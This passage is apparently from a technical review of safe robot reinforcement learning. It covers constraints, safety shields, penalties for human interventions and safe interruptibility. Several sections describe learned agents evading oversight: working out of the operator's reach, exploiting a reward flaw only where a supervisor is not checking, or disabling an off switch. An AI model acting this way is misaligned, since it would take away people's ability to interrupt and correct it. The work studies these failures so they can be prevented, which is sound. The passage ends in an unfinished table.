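where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a penalty that the algorithm adjusts itself. If the robot causes more stops than the limit allows, λ rises. If it causes fewer, λ falls, though never below zero.

In the example with the three ways to insert a part, suppose the limit is 1 stop per 100 insertions. The penalty starts at zero and rises at each update by half a point for each stop above the limit. The fast arm causes 5 stops per 100, so each update adds 2 points. After seven updates the penalty is 14, above the threshold of 12.5, and the arm slows down. It then causes 1 stop per 100, so the penalty stays at 14. If the designer had set the limit to zero, the penalty would have kept rising past 50 and the arm would have taken the detour behind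 the fixture. Real training is noisier, but the example shows why a limit of zero is risky when the robot has an easy way to stay away.

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, took the idea further and used no ordinary reward. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescoping legs with wheels. They wrote the whole task of standing up as limits, including the final position of each leg, contact between body and floor, and the speed of the hip joints. The multipliers rose for limits that were hard to meet, and the one for a level body fell again once the robot could keep itself level. The robot learned to stand up in simulation and did so on real hardware from all 19 starting poses. Five hand-written reward functions failed, as did Constraints as Terminations and another algorithm that uses multipliers. Three of the five kinds of limit for Tachyon 3 apply only at the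 last moment of an episode, and both algorithms also failed on a limit of this kind in a separate pendulum test.

A limit of this type restricts an average, so the robot may comply and still cause one serious collision among many harmless insertions, especially if every stop counts the same. Constrained learning also does not guarantee that the robot will respect the limit in a new situation, so a robot that works near people needs a separate safety function however it was trained.

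### A shield that stops the robot

Thumm and Althoff built a shield for a simulated arm beside a moving person. The policy picks a new target for the joints every 200 milliseconds. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield calculates all the space the person could occupy before the arm comes to rest, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second, and the space the arm would move through. If the two spaces cannot overlap, the arm continues for one more step. Otherwise it performs the braking movement that the shield checked one step earlier. The arm starts at rest and never moves without a verified way to stop, so it always stops before a person can touch it. The guarantee holds only if the sensors locate the person within a known error.

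In one experiment with random goals, the arm hit the person in about 20 per cent of episodes without a shield and in none with it. It reached the goal in about 65 per cent of episodes either way. In another experiment, the person stood in the direct path. Without the shield, the arm collided in almost every episode early on and in about 25 per cent later, and it never learned to get past the person. With the shield, it learned to go around, probably because collisions no longer cut its attempts short.

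A shield has drawbacks, however. It may brake abruptly, and the arm loses time after each stop. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff therefore added a second check that runs before each action. It tests whether the robot could carry out the whole action and then stop without meeting an obstacle. The shield itself only looks one short step ahead, so the new check finds problems earlier. They compared two ways of changing an action that fails:

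- *Proactive replacement* draws random actions until one passes the check. If none does within a set number of tries, the robot performs a neutral action, such as not moving.
- *Proactive projection* looks for a safe action close to the original. It shortens the planned movement to the longest stretch that stays clear of the space an obstacle could reach. If the robot is already inside that space, it moves to the nearest point outside.

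The shield remains active in both cases, so a poor choice cannot cause a collision.

They first tested both methods in OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks. In one task, a simple cylindrical robot moves to a target among hazards. In the other, it moves to the right button among moving obstacles. Both tasks have two levels of difficulty, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The researchers trained every version ten times for 2 million steps. The shield prevented every violation in the target task. In the button task, the only violations were presses of the wrong button, which the shield did not cover. Projection greatly reduced the number of interventions and lost only a little reward. Replacement helped less, because random draws often failed to find a safe action. A version with a Lagrange multiplier earned less reward than projection but pressed the wrong button much less often.

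The second test used a simulated six-joint arm that had to reach a point near a moving person. With the shield alone, interventions occurred in 7.5 per cent of steps early in training and 2.5 per cent at the end. Both new methods reduced the final rate to about 0.25 per cent. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. The version with a multiplier never learned a policy that both did the task well and reduced interventions, even after extensive tuning. The researchers also ran the policies on a real arm but showed these runs only in a video.

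The tenfold reduction comes from a check placed in front of the policy, so it doesn't show that the policy itself learned to keep clear. If a trainer removes the check, the stops may return. On the real arm, both methods also moved the robot out of the person's reach. This makes its movements smoother, but the robot would also back away from an operator trying to take hold of its wrist.

Newer methods are meant to recover the performance lost to such filters. *SAGE* (2026) describes simulated robots that carry a load together. Adding a safety filter reduced collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand steps but also lowered the success rate from 67.3 to 59.3 per cent. With a new training method and the same filter, collisions fell to 0.5 and success rose to 71.0 per cent. *X-Safe* (2026) blocks unsafe actions for many types of robot arm and gives a probabilistic guarantee against collisions,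 but only where the surroundings hardly move, which excludes a person walking past.

For assembly work, *SHaRe-RL* (2025) limits force instead of movement. The arm may use a large force in free space, but the limit drops as soon as the arm touches something. This protects the parts and improves the training data, since force stops would otherwise cut episodes short.

### What a lower stop count can hide

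A robot can avoid stops by not doing its task. Solo-12 exceeded its torque limit only 0.3 per cent of the time on the sideways stairs, partly because it often would not climb them. When Chane-Sane and colleagues made the walking task itself a constraint, success on these stairs doubled to 85 per cent and violations rose to 1.8 per cent.

*SCoCaT* (2026) proves that Constraints as Terminations can trap a docking spacecraft in a similar way. Suppose the spacecraft earns 0.9 points per step while hovering near the port and 1 point per step once it has docked. At a discount factor of 0.99, hovering for ever is worth 90 points and staying docked is worth 100. If the final approach involves a violation that cuts future reward by 20 per cent, docking is worth 80, so the spacecraft hovers. The paper proposes checking at every step whether the spacecraft meets all the conditions for docking, and training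 it on this success signal without the cuts for violations. For the workbench arm, counting finished parts and episodes that run out of time would reveal paralysis.

Detours are harder to judge because the work still gets done. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that slows down near people and learns to choose its next job to reduce these slowdowns. Because the aim is to save time, task time is the right measure. But such a robot will tend to choose work away from the operator, whether or not it has learned to behave safely nearby.

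Counting near misses per pass close to a person shows whether the arm has become safer near people or only passes them less often. If the arm has 10 near misses in 1,000 insertions on the short route, and later has 1 while using that route only 100 times, the total has fallen by 90 per cent but the rate per pass is still 1 per cent. The arm would cause 10 near misses again if somebody removed the fixture.

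A robot can also obey every limit it is given and create a risk that those limits don't cover. In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) used the same termination method to train Solo-12 to climb, leap and crawl. The robot respected its motor limits but probably overloaded its batteries, because training included no limit on battery current. On Tachyon 3, a limit on body contact reduced the share of time the body touched the floor from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, but the highest joint speed rose from 3.0 to 8.9 radians per second. Adding a limit on joint speed reduced the highest speed to 1.1, but floor contact rose to 1.0 per cent. These are averages of ten runs, so the small differences in contact may be due to chance, but the large increase in speed probably is not.

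Dangerous force may go unnoticed if it isn't measured. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025), simulated robots trained without force or touch sensors sometimes finished a pushing task by shoving the object to its target with a large force, which a log of completed tasks would have recorded as a success.

| What the robot learned | Stops | Contact force | Near misses | Task time and completion |
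|---|---|---|---|---|
| To move carefully near people | Fewer | Lower | Fewer per close pass | Little change |
| To refuse or wait | Fewer | Lower | Fewer, with few close passes | More unfinished tasks |
| To take a detour | Fewer | Lower on average, unchanged in close passes | Fewer in total, same rate per close pass | Often longer |
| To press where no sensor triggers a stop | Fewer | Unchanged or higher on a separate sensor | Unchanged | Little change |

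The force reading has to come from a sensor that plays no part in triggering the stop, such as a dummy hand that the trainer places at different points along the arm. The trainer should record the whole distribution of forces, because a count of violations would miss an arm that has learned to push at 49 newtons under a limit of 50. The trainer should also record failed attempts. *SoloParkour* reports violation rates only for runs in which the robot crossed the whole course, so its rates leave out the robot's falls.

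## What a robot learns when human interventions are penalised

Penalties for force-limit stops are based on an event that a sensor can measure. Many trainers also penalise takeovers, in which an operator overrides the robot with a joystick or a second, hand-guided arm and returns control once the problem is solved. If each takeover reduces its reward, the robot learns to avoid whatever usually comes before one.

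### Why trainers penalise takeovers

Robots that train on real hardware often receive almost no reward until the end of an attempt. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, gave their robots 10 points for finishing a task and deducted 0.05 at every other step. If such a robot fails after 100 steps, the reward doesn't show which step went wrong. When a person takes over from the robot, the timing helps locate the mistake.

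Takeovers also require human labour. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested HIL-SERL, a widely used method that adds the operator's actions to the robot's experience but does not penalise takeovers. Operators had to control the robot in 34.3 per cent of all training steps. A trainer who wants the robot to work alone has a reason to reduce that share.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that an intervention shows only that the robot should not have carried on as it did. It doesn't show what the robot should have done instead or why the operator objected.

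### Three penalty rules

*RLIF* by Luo, Dong and colleagues (2024) uses the simplest rule, giving the robot −1 when a person intervenes and 0 at every other step. There is no reward for the task itself, so the robot can learn about the task only through the operator's decisions. An attempt without interventions incurs no penalty, and discounting makes a late intervention count less than an early one. The robot can therefore increase its return by doing the task well, but also by merely delaying an intervention.

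Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, use a much smaller penalty alongside a task reward. Their robot starts with a policy that imitates 20 human demonstrations. This policy stays fixed while a second network learns corrections to its movements. The robot receives 10 points for success and −2 for failure. When the operator takes over, each of the last three steps before the takeover loses

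0.05 × 0.6ⁱ

where i is 0 for the last step, 1 for the one before it and 2 for the one before that. The deductions are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 points, or 0.098 in total. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so the penalties never exceed about 0.2 points.

With such a low cap, the penalty gives the robot hardly any incentive to take a detour. The robot takes seven steps a second, and its discount factor is 0.97, so each extra step before success reduces the discounted value of that success by 3 per cent. When success is twenty steps away, one extra step reduces this value by about 0.16 points, which is more than the penalty for a takeover. Under RLIF's rule, a detour does not lower the robot's return.

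Iavorskaia and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm with five tasks: two versions of putting a peg in a hole, fitting a lid into a vent, and routing a cable around a post with either two or three cameras. After ten minutes of training, the robot succeeded in 50 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 0 to 90 per cent under HIL-SERL. By the end of training it succeeded in 88 to 100 per cent, up from 28 to 70 per cent with the policy it started from.

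Deng and colleagues also include a penalty in the objective of UniIntervene:

return − λ × (steps with a human intervention)

The paper gives no value for λ, though, and its training algorithm contains no step that subtracts the penalty. Instead, a learned module reduces the operator's work by taking over first. It estimates how close the robot is to finishing. If the estimate stagnates or falls for several steps, the module searches a memory of earlier recoveries for a similar situation and steers the robot towards the better state that followed.

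On five real tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3 per cent with HIL-SERL to 14.6 per cent, and average success rose from 81 to 88 per cent. The module acts before the operator needs to, and its own takeovers do not count as human ones, so the lower share is not evidence that the policy learned to avoid interventions.

### Many behaviours avoid intervention

Pronovost and colleagues examine what a robot can learn from avoiding interventions alone. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less:

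d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(situation s and action a at step t)

These shares add up to 1. If φ(s, a) is the probability that somebody intervenes when the robot takes action a in situation s, the policy's intervention rate is

Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

The shares that policies can achieve form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. The intervention rate is a weighted sum of these shares, so the policies with the lowest rate make up one face, which may be a corner, an edge or a larger flat side.

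Suppose the workbench arm has only three ways to insert a part: carelessly within the operator's reach, carefully within reach, and carelessly behind the fixture. Careless insertion leaves 10 of 100 parts crooked, and the operator pauses the arm for 9 of those 10 when it works within reach. Careful insertion leaves none crooked. Every policy is a mixture of the three methods, so the possible policies form a triangle with one method at each corner.

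The number of crooked parts ranges from 0 to 10 per hundred along the edge between careful insertion and the fixture. A penalty for pauses does not move the arm towards the end with fewer crooked parts, because the pause rate is zero along the whole edge.

Pronovost and colleagues call interventions informative if they leave a face on which every policy does the task about equally well. They measure this as the largest difference in true task reward between two policies on the face. If each straight part earns ten points, the difference along the edge is 1 point per insertion. If the operator could also pause the arm behind the fixture, only careful insertion would have a pause rate of zero, so an arm that avoided pauses would have to do the task well. A supervisor who intervenes at every departure from the best action leaves a single policy on the face, while one who objects to only one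 action in one situation leaves a great many.

Like a count of pauses, φ combines how often there is a reason to intervene with how often the operator can act on it. Improvement and loss of oversight can lie on the same edge because neither the theory nor a penalty based only on whether somebody intervened separates these two factors.

### Hovering instead of landing

Lunar Lander is a simple simulation in which a spacecraft must land in a marked area. Pronovost and colleagues programmed a rule that intervened whenever the craft descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF's reward learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground. Its behaviour also varied a lot between training runs. The theory predicts both results, because landing gently and never landing have the same intervention rate of zero.

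In another simulation, Half Cheetah, an agent trained in the same way was supposed to run, but it bounced up and down and moved forward only slowly.

The supervisor in Lunar Lander was a formula based on speed and height. Nothing in the simulation represented a person, a stop button or the ability to intervene, so the agent cannot have learned to escape from a supervisor. It learned to avoid a region where it lost points, and it received no reward for landing.

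The experiment shows that many behaviours satisfy the training signal equally well, and that the trainer can't tell beforehand which one the robot will learn. An arm penalised for human interventions might learn to work where the operator can't reach it, because that also avoids the penalty.

### Choosing with the help of a prior policy

The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose is Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT). It starts from a prior policy that already does the task to some extent, such as one that imitates demonstrations. Training then tries to minimise

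interventions + ω × distance from the prior policy

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of action probabilities differ. If ω is very small, the robot learns the policy closest to the prior among those that avoid interventions as far as possible. RLIF's learning algorithm gives a small bonus for varied actions, so the robot learns the most random of those policies.

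Suppose the workbench arm's prior policy chooses once per insertion, inserting carelessly within reach 50 per cent of the time, carefully 40 per cent of the time and behind the fixture 10 per cent of the time. RLIF and RIFT both eliminate careless insertion within reach. RLIF then divides the insertions equally between the other two options. RIFT preserves their four-to-one ratio, so the arm inserts carefully 80 per cent of the time and behind the fixture 20 per cent of the time.

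But if the prior had inserted carefully only 10 per cent of the time and used the fixture 40 per cent of the time, RIFT would send the arm behind the fixture 80 per cent of the time. Before using RIFT, a trainer should therefore check how often the prior policy already puts the robot out of reach.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that this kind of training never raises the intervention rate above the prior policy's, and that it lowers the rate unless it is already minimal. The guarantee doesn't cover task success or the operator's ability to intervene. They also prove that when several policies remain, no fixed rule for choosing among them is best for every possible task.

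The theory rests on several assumptions:

- Some policy never triggers an intervention.
- The probability of an intervention depends only on the current situation and action.
- The robot could adopt any policy, including any random mixture of actions. A real neural network can only approximate this.
- The prior policy gives every action at least some probability.

The prior must also contain task information that the interventions lack. Pronovost and colleagues tested a prior that had learned only from intervention penalties. It succeeded in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT hardly changed that rate.

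Other tests used a supervisor who broke the assumptions. In one set of Lunar Lander runs, RIFT succeeded 99 per cent of the time and RLIF 62 per cent. When each intervention came 32 steps late, RIFT stayed at 99 per cent, but RLIF fell to 1 per cent because the penalty now followed actions that had little to do with the mistake. RIFT still succeeded 95 per cent of the time when the supervisor missed 99 per cent of the steps that called for an intervention. Unnecessary interventions did more harm because they cut attempts short. RIFT's success rate was 91 per cent when about 90 per cent of attempts had at least one unnecessary intervention, and 61 per cent when 99 per cent did.

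In a further test, the rule triggered interventions during descents that even the expert policy made. RIFT then approached the landing area more slowly than the expert or the prior policy, and after a failed landing the craft circled back to try again. In this case, avoiding interventions led to a better way of doing the task. But when the rules concerned only horizontal movement, some RIFT agents crashed into the ground.

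A robot can learn to avoid interventions even when they carry no penalty. Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty to zero but treated each intervention as a termination. The agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore treats an intervention as a truncation and estimates the return the agent would have earned by continuing.

No people took part in any of these experiments. In most of them, the supervisor was a program that compared each action with the best available one and intervened if the gap exceeded a set margin. Pronovost and colleagues chose simulation because it is hard to control when human subjects intervene. But a penalty's effect depends on that timing, and people do not behave much like the program.

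### Why operators step in

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots. Each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, such as lifting a block or moving a can. The participants watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the arm in three dimensions. They controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps recorded across about 2,000 attempts.

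Teegavarapu and colleagues judged the robot's actions using value estimates from a separate, highly successful policy that they trained for each task. The robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not somebody took over, but its progress over the preceding steps differed. People tended to take over after the estimated value had stopped rising or had begun to fall. This held for all eight participants.

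The researchers then tried to predict interventions in data they had set aside. A rule based on stalled progress predicted 61 per cent of the interventions, and 17.5 per cent of its predictions were correct. A rule based on the quality of the latest action, like the one RLIF's simulated supervisor uses, predicted 45 per cent, and 11.4 per cent of its predictions were correct. Random guesses at the observed rate were correct 8.4 per cent of the time. Progress is therefore the better predictor, but it leaves most of the timing unexplained.

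The instructions probably influenced this result. Participants learned an intervention protocol beforehand and stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. Because the arm was simulated, there was no risk of injury to prevent. The study is good evidence that operators often take over from a slow robot, but it cannot show how often they take over because of danger.

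The same penalty discourages different behaviour in other laboratories, because their operators follow different rules for intervening. Operators for Res-HIL took over when a movement was likely to cause failure or damage, or to take the robot so far off course that it could not recover. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent interventions over minor mistakes made training less efficient and the policy too dependent on help, so they wrote a procedure for when to intervene.

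People may also intervene because of personal preference. In the Q-OIL study, people's corrections often differed from what the robot did at the end of training, although both approaches succeeded in about 70 to 80 per cent of attempts. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this to different ways of doing the same task, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. This evidence is indirect because the researchers compared how people corrected the robot but did not ask them why they took over.

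The human's correction was better than the robot's action in only 52 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the participant, and about 30 per cent of takeovers moved the robot further from its goal.

For the workbench arm, a takeover might follow a near-collision, a long pause above the housing, or a good grasp that the operator would have made from the other side. If all three carry the same penalty, the arm learns to avoid all three. It may then speed up near the operator, because people get impatient with a slow approach and take over, even though slowing down keeps the arm safe and within the operator's reach.

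### Does the penalty help?

The best evidence for penalising interventions comes from Iavorskaia and colleagues, who removed parts of their method one at a time. On the easier peg task, the complete method reached 100 per cent success after 8 minutes. Without the intervention penalty, the robot reached only 92 per cent after 30 minutes, and the operator had to step in throughout. The operators took over only when they expected failure, damage or an unrecoverable error, so most takeovers probably marked a real problem.

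However, this test covered a single easy task, and imitating the operator's corrections mattered more than the penalty. Without that imitation, the robot's success rate was just 20 per cent. The penalty helped a robot that also had a task reward and human actions to copy.

Penalising interventions has worked much less well with real people when the penalty is the main training signal. In a second study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, four operators supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF, which trains mainly on this penalty, failed to learn either task within the limits of 8,000 steps for lifting and 12,000 for moving a can. HIL-SERL, which has no such penalty, also failed, so the short training time must be part of the explanation.

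Other methods learn quickly without penalising takeovers. SiLRI, developed by Zhao and colleagues, stays close to the operator's actions where operators act consistently and relies more on the task reward where they do not. It reached 90 per cent success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On a task of hanging a decorative knot on a hook, it reached a stable 100 per cent success rate after an hour.

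Q-OIL goes further and gives a bonus for the operator's actions during a takeover. This creates the opposite risk, that the robot might learn to make mistakes in order to be helped. That could happen if the bonus spread backwards to the preceding steps and raised the value of the mistakes that led to the takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this spread by using two value estimates. One includes the bonus and is used to choose actions, while the other leaves it out and supplies the value of future steps. In a small navigation test with only one estimate, the bonus spread across the map and the agent got stuck.

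Using two estimates, a real two-armed robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, succeeding in 50 per cent of attempts. A comparable method without the bonus never completed the task. The operator controlled the robot for 18.1 per cent of training steps with the bonus and 25.2 per cent without it.

The SiLRI and Q-OIL results show that a robot can learn quickly without a penalty for human interventions. Neither method was compared with a version that had such a penalty, so the results don't show that a small one is harmful.

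A small, capped penalty is defensible if the robot also has a task reward, the operators take over only for real errors, and the robot can't move out of their reach. If it can, the penalty has to be low enough that the robot doesn't gain by doing so. At the workbench, the robot earns half a point less per insertion by going behind the fixture than by working slowly within reach. If the operator pauses the slow arm twice per 100 insertions, a penalty of more than 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 points per pause makes going behind the fixture the better option for the robot. This threshold falls if the operator pauses the arm more often, so a previously harmless penalty can be too high with a nervous or impatient operator.

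### Takeover counts and the chance to intervene

| Method | Effect of a takeover on the reward | Other training signals | How the study counted interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF, as tested by Pronovost and colleagues | −1 | A bonus for varied actions | Share of attempts with an intervention |
| RIFT | −1 | Closeness to a prior policy | Share of attempts with an intervention |
| Res-HIL | −0.098, for at most two takeovers | Success and failure; imitation of the operator | Share of steps under human control |
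| UniIntervene | −λ per step in the objective, with no value given | Task reward | Share of steps under human control |
| Q-OIL | A bonus for the operator's actions | Success; imitation of the operator | Share of steps under human control; number of takeovers |
| SiLRI | None | Success and a small cost per step; imitation of the operator | Share of steps under human control |

The five papers report how often people intervened, but none reports how often an operator who had reason to intervene could have done so in time. When interventions became rarer, the robots usually also succeeded more often. This suggests that many of the reasons to intervene had disappeared, but it does not show whether operators had as much control as before.

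The operators of the real arms also held or sat beside a control device that worked wherever the arm moved. The robot therefore could not put the device out of reach the way the workbench arm does with the pause button on its wrist. As a result, these experiments provide no evidence on whether a penalty would teach a robot to avoid its operator.

Even with the controls at hand, an operator needs time to notice a problem. In the vent task, the robot had to insert the lid one edge first. After training with HIL-SERL, it sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts. Successful insertions took 2.04 seconds on average under HIL-SERL, compared with 5.98 seconds under Res-HIL, so an operator watching the faster robot had about a third of the time to spot a wrong approach and take over. The robot probably did not speed up to avoid the operator, because HIL-SERL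 does not penalise takeovers.

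## Keeping human stops out of what the robot optimises

An operator stop can lower the return even after its penalty is removed, because of how the log ends the episode and what action it records while the arm stands still. Pronovost and colleagues' agent learned to avoid interventions that carried no penalty but ended the episode. The trainer has to set up the log so that a protective stop lowers the value of the movement that caused it, while an operator stop leaves the values unchanged.

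### What an unpenalised ending costs

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and could go on doing so indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Then the operator presses pause and the recording ends. The algorithm now needs a target for the last action, which is the number it moves that action's value towards. If the log marks the pause as a termination, the algorithm assumes no further reward and the target is 1. If the log marks it as a truncation, the algorithm adds its own discounted estimate of the value of continuing, which is called bootstrapping, and the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

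The robot loses 99 points from the termination even though the reward formula contains no penalty. This loss grows as the robot improves. Early in training, when continuing is worth only 10 points, the robot loses 9.9 points from a termination.

Even rare stops make a large difference. If the operator stops the arm after 1 in 100 steps on the short route, and each stop counts as a termination, the value V of working there satisfies

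V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V

which gives about 50. Behind the fixture, where nobody can pause the arm, the value is still 100. With truncation, both routes are worth 100.

If the reward is negative, the effect reverses, as with the robot that did best by crashing early. A robot with a negative reward gains by getting the operator to stop it.

### From time limits to operator stops

Most of the work on truncation concerns time limits. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move cost a point, and episodes ended after three steps. When the algorithm treated the time limit as a termination, the agent always headed for the nearest goal. With bootstrapping, it learned to head for the 50-point goal, which is the better choice if nothing cuts the attempt short. They also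 used bootstrapping to train a simulated one-legged robot, which practised in episodes of 200 steps but learned to hop for at least a million, or about two hours.

Many trainers encounter the distinction between termination and truncation in Gymnasium, a software library that connects learning algorithms to simulated tasks. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with a car race. If the end of the last lap is treated as a termination, the car may cross the line so fast that it would crash a moment later, whereas if it is treated as a truncation, the car learns to drive as if the race went on.

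Their definitions don't fit an operator stop well. A termination can have any cause that depends on the robot's state, while a truncation depends on time. An operator who presses pause because a part looks crooked is reacting to the state, so a programmer who follows the definitions literally would log a termination and create the 99-point loss.

Pardo and colleagues argue more broadly that bootstrapping is appropriate whenever something outside the environment ends the recording. But neither paper discusses a person stopping a robot. In RIFT, Pronovost and colleagues did treat interventions as truncations, but the supervisor was a program. Doing the same for a person with a pause button is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on who ends the recording.

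Bootstrapping needs reliable value estimates, as Pardo and colleagues point out, and these are hardest to get at an operator stop. Suppose the operator always pauses the arm just before a crooked part jams. The training data then contains no jams, so the network may estimate the value of continuing at close to 100. Truncation removes the penalty for being stopped but can also hide the harm done by the mistake, so the trainer has to penalise the mistake separately, for instance by measuring the angle of every part and deducting points for crooked ones whether or not anyone pressed pause.

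### Safely interruptible agents

Often the operator pauses the arm for a few seconds and the episode carries on. Orseau and Armstrong analysed this case in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If we count one reward per job, fetching earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. The interruptions have unintentionally changed its task.

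Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than as an event in its surroundings. The probability of each action becomes

θ × I × (interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (the agent's own policy)

Here I indicates whether someone has called for an interruption. The interruption policy is what the agent should do in response, such as standing still. θ is the probability that the agent obeys the call, not how often people press the button.

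An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still becomes optimal for the task without interruptions. This must hold for any pattern of interruptions and any interruption policy, under some schedule in which θ rises to 1. Such an agent eventually acts as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, but still obeys when somebody does.

An agent that maximises its reward with the interruptions included is not safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong show this with an agent that has a discount factor of 0.5. It can earn 0.9 points per step by staying in one place or 1 point per step by moving to a second place. Without interruptions, the discounted totals are 1.8 for staying and 2 for moving. People can interrupt the agent only in the second place, and it earns nothing when they do. If they succeed at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so the agent stays where it is. The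 workbench arm behaves similarly when it goes behind the fixture because of the operator's pauses.

Whether a learning algorithm arrives at this behaviour depends on a small detail of its target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the *best* next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action *actually executed*

Suppose the arm moves to a spot where the operator pauses it half the time. Advancing from there is worth 100, and being held still is worth 60. With a reward of 1 for the step and a discount factor of 0.99, Q-learning gives the move to this spot a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, regardless of the pauses. Sarsa's targets average 1 + 0.99 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) = 80.2, so it learns a lower value for moving there. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the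 target from the agent's own policy instead of using the action that was executed.

The proofs assume bounded rewards, suitably shrinking learning rates, and a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. They also require the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often. Interruptions can prevent this, because if the operator always halts the arm at a certain spot, the arm never does anything there except halt.

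In the theory, the agent sometimes ignores the button during training to guarantee enough exploration. Under one permitted schedule, it obeys each call to stop with probability θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the agent still ignores about 7 per cent of calls after a million steps, which is nearly 14 hours of training for an arm that takes twenty steps a second.

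A schedule that sometimes ignores the stop button would be unacceptable on a real arm, and the EU's machinery rules forbid anything that impedes a stop. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that such schedules are designed for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, which is unlikely in practice. If the operator steps in only some of the time, the arm can learn from the other occasions. If the operator always steps in at a certain point, the proof no longer covers a button that always works, and the trainer has to get the missing experience elsewhere, for example in simulation.

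Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled stops as an open problem. An arm that acts as if nobody would ever stop it may start an insertion two seconds before the end of a shift and leave the part half seated. The robot should plan for a normal stop at a known time, and finish the task or put down the part before then.

### When the executed action differs from the command

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis beyond interruptions. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of situations, actions, rewards, a discount factor and a rule for what happens after each action. Langlois and Everitt add a function

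P(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the robot executes action a in situation s if its policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. The function can represent an operator's pause, a safety shield or a worn motor. Because it may depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the neural network before letting the robot proceed.

A robot could increase its reward in two ways when something modifies its actions. It could bring about situations in which modifications are rarer, as the arm does behind the fixture. Langlois and Everitt call a learning algorithm's tendency to favour this an adversarial state incentive. The robot could also choose commands that escape modification in its current situation, such as a movement just slow enough to pass a filter. They call a tendency to favour this an adversarial policy incentive.

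Which incentive arises depends on what the algorithm optimises. Q-learning's equations include the rule for what happens after an executed action, but not the function that modifies actions. Their solution is therefore the best policy for a world without modifications, and neither incentive arises. The same holds for Virtual Sarsa, which, like Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in its target from the policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action instead, so it accounts for future modifications but not the current one, and only the state incentive arises. An evolution strategy tries many variants of a policy and favours those with the highest total reward. It can produce both kinds of avoidance.

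Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications just as Q-learning does, even though it learns about the policy it is currently following (on-policy) and Q-learning learns about another one (off-policy). This corrects a common explanation among researchers, that an algorithm's response to modifications depends on whether it is on-policy or off-policy.

In one experiment, an agent first chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. In simulation, it earned 0 points for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earned 2 and 3 points respectively. A supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it act in reality. If the policy exploited the flaw, the supervisor aborted the real attempt and the agent lost 3 points.

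For each algorithm, all 100 training runs produced the same policy. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to choose reality and try to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept aborting their attempts. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose simulation and exploit the flaw there, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which completed the task properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality.

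Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, despite their low reward, because their failures show the supervisor that something is wrong with the reward. However, being stopped doesn't make such an agent better at the task. A workbench arm trained this way would need pausing just as often until it learned from its task reward to insert parts straight.

### The off switch and the whisky

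Langlois and Everitt also tested the four algorithms in two existing grid worlds that call for opposite responses. In Off-Switch, the agent has to reach a goal, but on the way there is a 50 per cent chance that a supervisor halts it for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by detouring to a button that disables the off switch. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky is on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on a random action replaces the agent's choice 90 per cent of the time. A good agent would leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky.

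| Algorithm | Value used for the next step | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
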